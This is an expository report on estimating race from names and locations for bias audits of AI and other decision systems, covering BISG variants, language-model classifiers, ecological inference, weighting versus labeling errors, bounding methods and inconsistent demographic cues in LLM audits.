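The size of the area also affects how accurate the estimate is. Clark, Curiel and Steelman (2022) note in *Minmaxing of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* that researchers use areas of widely varying sizes. According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), matching people to ZIP codes brings most of the gain in accuracy, but matching them to census blocks, the smallest units the census reports, works best.

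Block-level estimates can fail because the census often records nobody from a given group in a block where some members live. P(group | place) is then zero, so the whole product is zero whatever the surname. For example, BISG gives someone named Gutiérrez no chance of being Hispanic if the census recorded no Hispanic residents in their block. Imai and colleagues compared about 38 million voters in six Southern states, most of whom had reported their race, with the 2010 census. Just under a million lived in a block where the census had counted no one of their race, including 1% of white voters and 20% of Asian voters.

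fBISG, a "fully Bayesian" version of BISG, treats the census count as an imperfect measurement. In every block, it adds one person to each group's count, plus the other people in the auditor's file who live there and whom it currently estimates to belong to that group. It repeatedly re-estimates each person's race in turn, because each estimate affects those for the neighbors. For example, suppose a population has only white and Hispanic people, and the census counted 49 white residents and nobody else in one block. Adding one to each count gives 50 and 1. If a surname is 100 times as common among Hispanic people as among white people, the odds that a newcomer with that name is Hispanic are 100 × 1/50, or 2 to 1, whereas BISG gives zero.

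fBISG lowered the overall error rate from 16.7% to 13.2% using census surnames alone. Adding first and middle names from other states' voter rolls lowered it to 12.0%. The proportion of Asian voters whom the method failed to recognize as Asian dropped from 50% to 30%.

BISG has few uses outside the United States because hardly any other country publishes surnames by ethnic group. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) replace the surname table with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. Their method checks these lists by grouping similar names and comparing where people with those names live with where each ethnic group lives. If a set of names is more common in districts where one group makes up a larger share of the population, the names probably belong to that group. The researchers tested the method on records including Lebanon's voter registry.

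### Who gets the wrong label

BISG produces probabilities, but many users label each person with their most likely group. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, did this for the 2018 voter rolls of Florida and North Carolina, using surname, census tract and party registration. About 15% of labels were wrong in each state, but the error rate varied greatly by race.

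| Self-reported race | Wrong label, Florida | Wrong label, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |

Most of BISG's errors were non-white voters labeled as white. It made this error for 25% of non-white voters in Florida and 32% in North Carolina, but it rarely labeled non-Black voters as Black.

The errors also depended on neighborhood income. For Black voters, the error rate approached 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly 100% in the richest tracts. For white voters, it was highest in the poorest tracts. Argyle and Barber attribute this to "local minorities", people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbors. In the example above, the method gives a Black resident of the 5% tract a 17% probability of being Black, so the rule labels her as not Black,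 along with every other Black resident there who has the same surname. High-income tracts tend to have few Black residents, so the rule makes this mistake most often there. Minority women are especially hard to classify, probably because many take a husband's surname and some marry outside their group.

Dasanaike repeated the analysis for North Carolina by ZIP code area. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, an increase of 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of median household income. An auditor who used these labels to compare Black and white customers would identify mostly the Black customers from poorer neighborhoods, which can distort the measured disparity.

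Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the income pattern to the uninformative figure that BISG uses for rare surnames, because the pattern weakened greatly when they used their name-based estimates. But they drew that conclusion from voters whose surnames aren't in the census table, about 12% of their sample. The table includes all the surnames that Argyle and Barber blame, such as Johnson and Brown. Better estimates for rare surnames can't correct the estimate for a Black customer named Johnson in a mostly white suburb, although using her first name might.

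Argyle and Barber's remedy is to feed the BISG probabilities into a second model, a random forest, together with age, sex, party, neighborhood income and other data. They trained it on Florida voters and gave extra weight to smaller groups. In North Carolina, whose voters were not in the training data, the model reduced the error rate for Black voters from 34% to 27%, while the rate for white voters rose from 7% to 8%. An auditor using this method would need similar personal data and a set of people whose race is known.

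A simpler precaution is to keep the probabilities instead of converting them to labels. If they are accurate, 17 of every 100 people with a 17% probability of being Black are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct count of 17, while labels give a count of zero. Chasalow and colleagues found that labels overstated the white share of Florida's voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

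Such problems can exist even when published accuracy figures are high. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, which uses BISG labels from a credit bureau, cites concordance statistics of 0.93 for Black and white borrowers. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one non-Black borrower, BISG gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93% of the time. A method that ranks people this well can still put a third of Black people below the cutoff.

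### Language models as classifiers

Language models can also estimate race from a name and location, without census tables. In January 2026, Dasanaike tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, by giving them a name and a county and asking them to choose a racial group from a fixed list. The main Florida sample had 10,000 voters, 2,500 from each of four groups. Gemini classified 83.8% of them correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The difference was largest for Black voters, with 82% classified correctly by Gemini and 49% by BISG. The smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, was less accurate overall than BISG, at 62.3%.

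The 16-point gap overstates Gemini's advantage. BISG used only the surname and county, while Gemini was also given the first name. When Dasanaike withheld first names, Gemini's accuracy was 76.0%. A balanced sample also disadvantages BISG, because its predictions depend partly on each group's share of the county population. Asian voters made up 25% of the sample but only about 2% of Florida's electorate. In a separate set of local officials, about 65% of them white, Gemini scored 90.4% and BISG 84.5%. Some voter records may also have been in the models' training data. Dasanaike considers this plausible for North Carolina, which posts its voter file online, but less likely for Florida, where people must request it.

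Dasanaike removed parts of the prompt to measure how much each part contributed. The table shows accuracy in Florida for four of the models.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| Full name only | 82.8% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| Surname and county | 76.0% | 69.9% | 67.7% | 58.0% |
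| Surname only | 69.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 59.0% |

Adding the county to a full name raised Gemini's accuracy by only 1 percentage point and GPT-4o's by 0.3. Adding it to a surname alone raised Gemini's accuracy by 6.3 points, so a first name makes most of the county's information redundant. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect than adding the county to a full name, with accuracy ranging from 75.7% to 81.3% across six phrasings in a subsample of 300 voters. Replacing the county with a ZIP code made no difference in a similar subsample, perhaps because the model has little information about individual ZIP codes.

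Geography adds little to a full name in the main US samples, but an auditor can't assume the same for other places or models. Adding the county raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 5 points and lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's by more than 8. Among the local officials, adding the city raised Gemini's accuracy from 81.4% to 90.4%. A city is often a more specific clue than a county, and the models may have encountered some of these officials by name and city, although Dasanaike did not test whether they had.

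Gemini's errors for Black voters in North Carolina had no statistically significant relation to neighborhood income, though the result was close to the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). For Hispanic voters, both Gemini and BISG made more errors in richer areas.

Language models can also use categories that the US census lacks, but with very uneven results. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3% of a balanced sample of Lebanese voters. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but for only 12% of Roman Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other Christians. In a sample from Uganda's voter roll, it classified 24.7% of people as Baganda, compared with 16.5% in the census. An auditor who used the Ugandan labels would overcount the country's largest ethnic group and could misjudge how a model treats smaller ones.

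### Labeling people with the kind of model under audit

If an auditor uses a language model to assign race and then tests whether a language model treats the races differently, both models may misidentify the same people. Suppose a lender's model identifies 80 of 100 Black applicants as Black from their names and scores those 80 ten points lower than similar white applicants. Black applicants lose eight points on average. An auditor who labels the applicants with the same model will find a gap of ten points, because the model puts the other 20, who received normal scores, in the white group.

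The error can also hide harm. If the model penalized the other 20 because of their addresses, their low scores would lower the average for the group labeled white and make the gap look smaller. Labels from the model under audit are suitable for testing whether it treats people differently according to the race it infers, but much less so for measuring how it treats people who are in fact Black.

Using a model from another company only partly solves the problem, because companies train on much of the same text and their models may misclassify the same names. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, all six models recognized Black and Asian voters less often than white and Hispanic ones. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

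When auditors use a language model to infer race, data from outside the models can remove the circularity. The best check is to measure the labeler's errors on a sample of people who have stated their own race. Census geography also helps. A language model that Chasalow and colleagues used put "Lee" on its list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. Used alone, the list would have misclassified many of them as Asian. ℓBISG guards against this by comparing the names with the known distribution of each group, so its final estimates do not depend only on the model's associations.

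### Faults in the location itself

All these methods assume that the recorded location is right and that the census describes the people who live there. Geocoding can fail when an address contains a typing error, belongs to a new building or is only a post office box. Some software then returns the center of the ZIP code, which puts the person in whichever tract contains that point. Discarding such records can skew the sample, because people whose addresses can't be geocoded may differ from everyone else.

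An auditor of a chatbot may have only a user's IP address. Databases that match IP addresses to places usually get the country right, but they are less reliable for cities and seldom precise enough to identify a census tract. Mobile networks often route customers' traffic through a distant city, and a virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's IP address with that of a server, which may be in another country. The databases often return exact coordinates anyway, so an auditor can easily look up the wrong tract.

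ZIP codes cause a different mismatch because the census areas that approximate them consist of whole blocks. The Census Bureau generally assigns a block to the ZIP code most common among its addresses, so a household whose ZIP code is less common in its block can end up in a neighboring area. Codes that serve only post office boxes or a single large organization generally have no census area, so an auditor must drop those records or find the street addresses.

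Census counts are imprecise. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups. The Census Bureau also added random noise to the detailed 2020 figures to protect confidentiality. The noise pushed some counts in the surname tables below zero, and the Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) offers researchers a version that keeps these negative numbers. An error of three people hardly matters in a tract of 4,000 but can greatly change the apparent makeup of a block of 20. Blocks gave the best BISG estimates in earlier research, but an auditor using 2020 data has to weigh the precision of blocks against the noise.

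Neighborhoods also change after the count. By late 2026 the 2020 census is more than six years old, and ACS figures for tracts average five years of responses. Imai and colleagues had to use the 2010 census with voter records from 2020 and 2021, so moves over the decade probably explain why many voters lived in blocks where that census had found no one of their race. This was true of 31% of Asian voters in South Carolina. Imai and colleagues warn that errors may be particularly large for fast-growing groups, such as Asian and Hispanic Americans. The opposite error can occur in a gentrifying district, where new white residents may get a high probability of being Black because the figures describe the people they replaced.

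Finally, a location may not be where the person lives. Census figures describe residents, but a phone's position at noon often shows where its owner works or studies. A downtown tract might have 2,000 residents and 50,000 daytime workers, and the residents' demographics are a poor guide to the workers'. Even with a correct home address, the people in an auditor's data may not resemble their neighbors. If a chatbot's users in a tract are mostly young graduates, starting from the composition of the whole tract will introduce error into every BISG estimate for those users.

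## What area averages can and cannot show about group differences

An auditor who groups a model's outputs by census tract knows each tract's average output and racial composition. But most audits are meant to determine how the model treats Black and white people, and an auditor cannot determine that from tract averages alone. The ecological fallacy is the error of assuming that a relationship between area averages also holds for individuals.

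Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over to show how area averages can mislead about individuals. The correlation between the Black share of the population and the illiterate share was 0.946 across nine large regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so the regional correlation had the right direction, but it greatly exaggerated the strength of the relationship.

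For immigrants, the area-level correlations even had the wrong sign. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born residents, and the individual correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. But the correlation was −0.619 across regions and −0.526 across states, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

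The area figures show how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. Averaging also removes the variation among people in the same area, so regional illiteracy rates can closely track the Black share of the population even when race is a poor predictor of whether a given person could read. For the same reason, if an audit finds a rank correlation of 0.9 between the Black share of tracts and a model's scores, this does not show that race explains most of the variation in individual scores.

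### One pair of averages, three different gaps

Suppose two areas have equal populations. Group A makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. A model's scores average 62 in the first area and 68 in the second. At least three situations could produce these averages.

| Within the areas | Scores of A and B, 80% area | Scores of A and B, 20% area | A overall | B overall | Gap |
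|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group scores the same everywhere | 60 and 70 | 60 and 70 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| A and B score the same as their neighbors | 62 and 62 | 68 and 68 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 3.6 |
| A scores 5 higher than B in each area | 63 and 58 | 72 and 67 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 0.4 |

All three rows have area averages of 62 and 68. In the top row, these are 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68. The middle row has these averages by construction. In the bottom row, they are 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 58 = 62 and 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 67 = 68.

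Because 80% of group A lives in the first area and 80% of group B lives in the second, A averages 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 68 = 63.2 in the middle row and B averages 0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 68 = 66.8. In the bottom row, A averages 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 72 = 64.8 and B averages 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 67 = 65.2.

If B scores g points higher than A within each area, the overall gap is 3.6 + 0.64 × g points. The area averages determine the 3.6, but g cannot be calculated from them. If A scored more than about 5.6 points higher than B within each area, A would have the higher overall average, even though the mostly-A area has the lower average.

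A gap of 10 would arise if the model responded only to names that signal group membership, and a gap of 3.6 if it responded only to the address. Data on more areas would not show which case applies, because scores can fall steadily as the share of group A rises in both cases.

### The same people in different areas

Area results also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. The same people can produce different findings when grouped into tracts, ZIP codes or counties, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose group A makes up 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of residents in four tracts of equal size, and the tracts' average scores are 60, 64, 66 and 70. An auditor who has only ZIP code data sees these tracts combined into pairs.

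| Tracts in each ZIP code | First ZIP code | Second ZIP code | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with 70%, 30% with 10% | 80% A, score 62 | 20% A, score 68 | 6 |
| 90% with 30%, 70% with 10% | 60% A, score 63 | 40% A, score 67 | 4 |
| 90% with 10%, 70% with 30% | 50% A, score 65 | 50% A, score 65 | 0 |

The size of the areas matters as well as their boundaries. Robinson's correlations were larger for regions than for states, and he noted that Gehlke and Biehl had reported the same tendency in 1934. His formula explains why:

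r_area = (r − r_within × √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²)) / (η_X × η_Y)

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, and r_within is the average correlation among people in the same area. η_X and η_Y run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. Merging small areas into larger ones makes each area more mixed, which lowers both η_X and η_Y. Dividing by a smaller number then raises the area correlation. The correlation within areas also rises, which lowers the area correlation, but Robinson found that this effect is usually weaker.

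An auditor can check whether the choice of areas affects the results by repeating the analysis with census tracts, ZIP codes and counties. If the results differ widely, the choice of areas partly explains them. If they are similar, the finding about areas is more reliable, but it may still not hold for individuals.

### Area income in place of personal income

Health researchers have tested area averages most thoroughly, because medical records often include an address but no income or education. Geronimus and Bound (1998), in *Use of Census-Based Aggregate Variables to Proxy for Socioeconomic Group*, linked national surveys to census data and found that health was much more weakly associated with the area measures than with people's own characteristics. Using tracts instead of ZIP codes, or the 1980 census instead of the 1970 one, made little difference. The area measures were also highly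 correlated with one another, so a result labeled "neighborhood income" could equally reflect neighborhood education. Geronimus and Bound concluded that researchers should not treat area measures as if they described individuals, or assume that each one captures the effect its name suggests.

Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, using census survey records of about 3.5 million US adults. The correlation between having an above-median household income and living in an above-median-income tract was only 0.232, and for counties it was 0.157. Classifying people by their tract's income put 38% of them on the wrong side of the median, compared with about half if they had been classified at random. Over roughly seven years, people with above-median household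 incomes had 68% lower odds of dying than everyone else, while people in richer tracts had only 22% lower odds than people in poorer ones.

Other research found the opposite error. *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics to Proxy Individual Socioeconomic Characteristics* (Geronimus, Bound and Neidert, 1996) reported that area measures tended to exaggerate the effects of individual ones, though not in every sample. *Using aggregate geographic data to proxy individual socioeconomic status* (Soobader, LeClere and colleagues, 2001) found that the estimated effects of income and education on self-rated health were larger when measured by tract or block group than by individual, and larger still in the earlier estimates for ZIP codes.

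The difference probably comes from what each study calculated. Moss and colleagues compared two halves of the country's tracts, but many people in each half have incomes that belong in the other, which shrinks the measured difference. A regression on average income estimates the effect of each additional dollar. Richer tracts also tend to have better housing and cleaner air, so that estimate includes some of the benefits of both. An auditor who replaces users' incomes with tract averages could therefore understate or overstate how differently a model treats poorer people, depending on the calculation.

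### Labels and weights

Many auditors have individual records with an estimated probability of group membership for each person, from the tract alone or from BISG, which adds the surname. They can turn these into group averages in two common ways. Let p_i be the probability that person i belongs to group A and Y_i the model's output for that person. Assigning everyone to the likeliest group gives

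average for A = Σ 1[p_i > ½] Y_i / Σ 1[p_i > ½]

where 1[p_i > ½] equals 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. Weighting by probability gives

average for A = Σ p_i Y_i / Σ p_i

For group B, the auditor replaces p_i with 1 − p_i. In the example with average scores of 62 and 68, everyone in the first area has a 0.8 probability of belonging to group A, and everyone in the second has a 0.2 probability. Labeling produces a gap of 6 points, which is wrong in all three situations. Weighting produces a gap of 3.6 points, which is right only if A and B have the same average score within each area.

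Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the errors of both methods. For two groups, their result for weighting comes to

weighted gap − true gap = −E[p(1 − p) × g] / (P(A) × P(B))

where E means the average over the population, g is how much higher B scores than A among people with the same area and surname, and P(A) and P(B) are the groups' overall shares. The formula assumes that the probabilities are correct, so better calibration cannot remove this error. It disappears if outcomes don't vary with race among people who share an estimate. It also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, because then few people have neighbors from the other group. If white applicants do better than Black applicants with the same surname in the same tract, weighting understates the gap.

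Weighting by BISG probabilities can understate a gap between groups by more than half. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested the method on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting gave 24.1. The estimated gap can therefore be badly wrong even when the probabilities give the correct number of people in each group.

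Labeling has an additional source of error. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighborhood with 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighborhood with the numbers reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. Labeling assigns each neighborhood to its majority group, so it counts the 30 approved members of the disadvantaged group as advantaged and the 30 rejected members of the advantaged group as disadvantaged. The estimated gap is then 100 points. Weighting gives the correct 40 points here because the lender treats everyone in a neighborhood the same.

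If the lender favors the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood, labeling and weighting both overstate the gap. Suppose it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighborhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, but labeling gives 46 and weighting gives about 18.

Chen and colleagues used about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Because the applicants had reported their race, the researchers could estimate it from the census tract alone and compare the results with those based on reported race. Labeling overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated were approved less often than those living elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps because, in most tracts, white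 applicants were approved more often than Black or Hispanic applicants.

Some auditors label only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a higher cutoff, such as 0.9, and discard the rest. In the mortgage data, this made the overstatement worse. It left 63% of applicants unlabeled, compared with 6.5% at a cutoff of 0.5, and kept only those in the most segregated tracts. The error was smaller at the lower cutoff partly because two opposite errors offset each other, which an auditor can't count on in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, labeling could err in either direction. Xin and colleagues also cite later mortgage research in which estimated race made gaps look smaller.

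Auditors of automated decisions may know everything the model received, an advantage over studies of human decisions. If a language model receives only a name and an address, its outputs for two people with the same name and address can differ only through random variation. Weighting is then unbiased, provided that the probabilities of race are correct for each combination of name and address. If the prompt also gives income and debts, the probabilities must take those into account. Otherwise, Black and white neighbors with different incomes will get different outputs but the same estimated probabilities of race, and weighting will again be biased.

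### Bounds that need no assumption about neighbors

When the auditor doesn't know how outcomes vary among people with the same estimate, the auditor can report every gap that fits the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that even unlimited data cannot determine the gap unless the proxies perfectly predict either group membership or the outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption. Their method requires one dataset with outcomes and proxies and another with proxies and race, and it assumes that proxies and race are related in the same way in both.

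For yes-or-no decisions, if a fraction p of an area's residents belongs to group A and the model approves a fraction y of all residents, then the fraction of residents who both belong to A and are approved lies between max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y).

Suppose the 62 and 68 in the earlier example are approval percentages. In the first area, between 42% and 62% of residents are approved members of A, and in the second, between 0% and 20%. The two areas have equal populations and A makes up half of the total, so adding these ranges puts A's overall approval rate between 42% and 82%. B receives the remaining approvals, so its rate is 88% when A's is 42%, and 48% when A's is 82%. The gap could be anything from 46 points in B's favor to 34 points in A's.

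Such wide ranges also occur with real data. Kallus and colleagues took 14,903 mortgage applications and used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range included both the true gap and zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the range. The public data had no surnames, and counties are less informative than tracts, so an auditor with BISG inputs should get narrower ranges.

Better proxies can make the method useful. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted both a patient's race and the right dose. With these markers, the ranges were narrow enough to show that a dosing algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose to Asian patients than to others. Few location-based audits will have proxies that strong.

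### The tax audit method

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, obtained much narrower bounds by adding an assumption they could check. The US Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race, so they used first name, surname and census block group to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Using 148 million tax returns for 2014, they then calculated the gap in audit rates both by weighting and by regression.

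The regression fits a straight line to outcomes and probabilities, and its slope is the estimated gap:

slope = Σ (Y_i − Ȳ)(p_i − p̄) / Σ (p_i − p̄)²

where Ȳ and p̄ are the averages. In the two-area example, a 6-point difference in scores over a 60-point difference in composition gives a gap of 10. This is correct if members of the same group score the same wherever they live.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. The first condition makes the weighted estimate too low, and the second makes the regression estimate too high. If both patterns are reversed, the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate too low, so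 the true gap still lies between them.

The bounds can fail when the gap between groups within each area runs in the opposite direction to the gap between areas. For example, if A scores 5 points higher than B in each area, but both groups score lower in the mostly-A area, the true gap of 0.4 lies outside the range of 3.6 to 10.

To test the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records that list race. Both held, and data from six other states gave similar results. The IRS audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not establish the direction of this gap. Estimating race from geography alone left the main findings largely unchanged. This is encouraging for bias auditors who lack people's names, but the same may not hold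 for other decisions.

The method was less reliable for subgroups. For people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the North Carolina data could not confirm the second condition. The true gap among those in the matched sample was slightly larger than the regression estimate, which was supposed to be the upper bound. An auditor using this method therefore needs data on some people of known race who resemble the population under study, and must recheck the conditions for each subgroup.

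*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) extends the approach to other fairness measures that compare group averages, including differences in error rates.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not capture these problems, so a narrow interval can miss the true gap. The interval around the weighted estimate of the tax audit gap ran from 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, although the true gap could have been as large as 1.34. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that uncertainty about the BISG probabilities usually adds little to the variance of the estimated gap.

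### Using surnames to estimate the gap within areas

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), replaces the assumption behind weighting. It lets outcomes differ by race among people with the same surname and address, but assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known.

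Suppose that in one tract, 90% of people with one surname are Black, as are 10% of people with another. A lender approves 50% of the first group and 66% of the second. If surname itself makes no difference, approval rates of 48% for Black residents and 68% for others explain both figures: 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 68 = 50, and 0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 68 = 66. The gap is 20 points, whereas weighting by the racial probabilities would have given 12.8 points with equal numbers of people under each surname. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to combine such comparisons across thousands of surnames and many places.

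For the North Carolina voters, BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, which removed about 80% of the error from weighting but was still below the true gap of 54.6. McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to US tax data and found that far fewer Black and Hispanic filers than white and Asian filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in homeownership alone could not explain this.

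Chasalow and colleagues consider BIRDiE's assumption more credible in many settings than the one behind weighting, and they used BIRDiE with their own race estimates. But the assumption fails when the decision-maker reacts to the name itself, which is a particular concern with a language model that reads applicants' names. It can also fail when a racial category combines groups with different surnames and incomes, such as Indian and Vietnamese Americans. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses more detailed ethnic information about names.

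BIRDiE also cannot reliably estimate group differences when an audit has only location data. Without surnames, the auditor would have to assume that location makes no difference to the outcome once race is known, which is rarely plausible for credit, housing or insurance.

### When the area result is enough

Some harms affect a whole neighborhood. If a model advises a company against opening a clinic in a district, or tells everyone who asks that the district is dangerous, residents of every race are affected. For such harms, an auditor can compare mostly Black and mostly white areas without estimating anyone's race. Public health agencies can also report their figures by area. Krieger (2004), in *The Public Health Disparities Geocoding Project Monograph*, proposed using addresses to calculate disease rates for areas with different socioeconomic conditions. Moss and colleagues distinguish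 area measures that stand in for personal income from those that describe an environment that itself affects health.

For these harms, area averages can even give the exact gap between groups. If everyone in an area bears the same harm, groups within the area don't differ, and weighting by area composition is unbiased as long as the population figures are right. In the two-area example, the gap is then 3.6 points. That figure would measure the gap in the advice about the clinic, but not in the advice's effects if Black and white residents differ in how much they need a clinic.

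An area-level result is also enough when the auditor wants to know whether a model responds to the neighborhood itself, which Agarwal and colleagues tested with paired loan files.

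## What a location cue tells a language model

Paired prompts can show that a model responds to a location, but not which of the location's traits cause the response. Suppose a chatbot recommends a lower starting salary to an accountant in Greenwood, Mississippi, than to an otherwise identical accountant in Burlington, Vermont. Greenwood is mostly Black and Burlington is mostly white, but Greenwood is also poorer, more rural and much hotter. It is in a Republican state, and it is less famous, so models have probably seen less text about it. Any of these differences could lower the recommended salary, and lower local wages might justify the gap. Repeating the two prompts a thousand times would measure the gap more precisely but would not separate its causes.

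### Information equivalence

Political scientists face the same problem when they change one detail of an imaginary situation and ask people to react. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, defined the condition that such experiments need. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they differ only in what they lead readers to believe about the trait under study. If Z is the version that person i reads and B_i is that person's beliefs about the background of the situation, the condition is

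B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every person i

Assigning the versions at random doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups of readers alike, but they may still imagine different situations.

In one experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons, which some versions described as a democracy and others as not a democracy. They were then asked about ten background features of the country, including its region, wealth and main religion. In the basic version, which gave few other details, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. Readers told that the country was a democracy were more likely to picture it as rich, mostly white and mostly Christian, because democracies tend to have these traits in the real world. Just as the political label changed beliefs about the country's region, a location cue can change beliefs about politics and much else.

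Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking readers to treat the situation as abstract did nothing. Stating more details, such as trade and alliances, reduced the differences on those details and closely related ones, but not on region, religion or race. Adding details can also make other differences larger. If the text places the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes a stronger clue to its religion. The best remedy was to make the type of government depend on chance. Readers were told that an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, which stayed democratic if the president survived and became a dictatorship if the president died.

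An auditor could adapt this remedy by writing that a housing lottery had assigned each applicant to a district. The model would then have less reason to infer that the two applicants differ, although the districts would still differ as they usually do.

Language models also fill in unstated details. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, studied models that play the part of human users in experiments. The model infers a simulated user's missing traits from the whole prompt, so changing another part of the prompt can change those traits even when the user's description stays the same. Specifying more traits relevant to the experiment reduced the resulting bias, but specifying less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. Extra detail can also make the simulation less realistic. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human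 Behavior* (2023), a model may give a stated trait more weight than people would in an ordinary decision.

### Different cues for the same group

Auditors can use whichever demographic cue is most convenient only if every cue for a group produces the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and a frontier model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The prompts contained questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

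The researchers signaled race in four ways and also asked the models to infer it. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label, such as "Black male" | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name, range across three lists | 4.7–11.2% | near 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
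| Earlier conversation by a Black user | under 2% | near 0% | under 2% |

Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue shifted the answer to each prompt from the answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts across prompts. The correlation averaged about 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same cue, but about 0.66 between different cues to the same race. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signaled did. Names and explicit labels were correlated fairly well, at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

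Even with a correlation of 0.98, Black and white users could still have received different answers. If a model told every Black user to ask for $2,000 less than the matching white user, the correlation would be 1. The researchers also compared average outcomes in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of them, Black users had higher outcomes with at least one cue and lower outcomes with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In 32% of cases, an auditor using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the gap than most cues supported.

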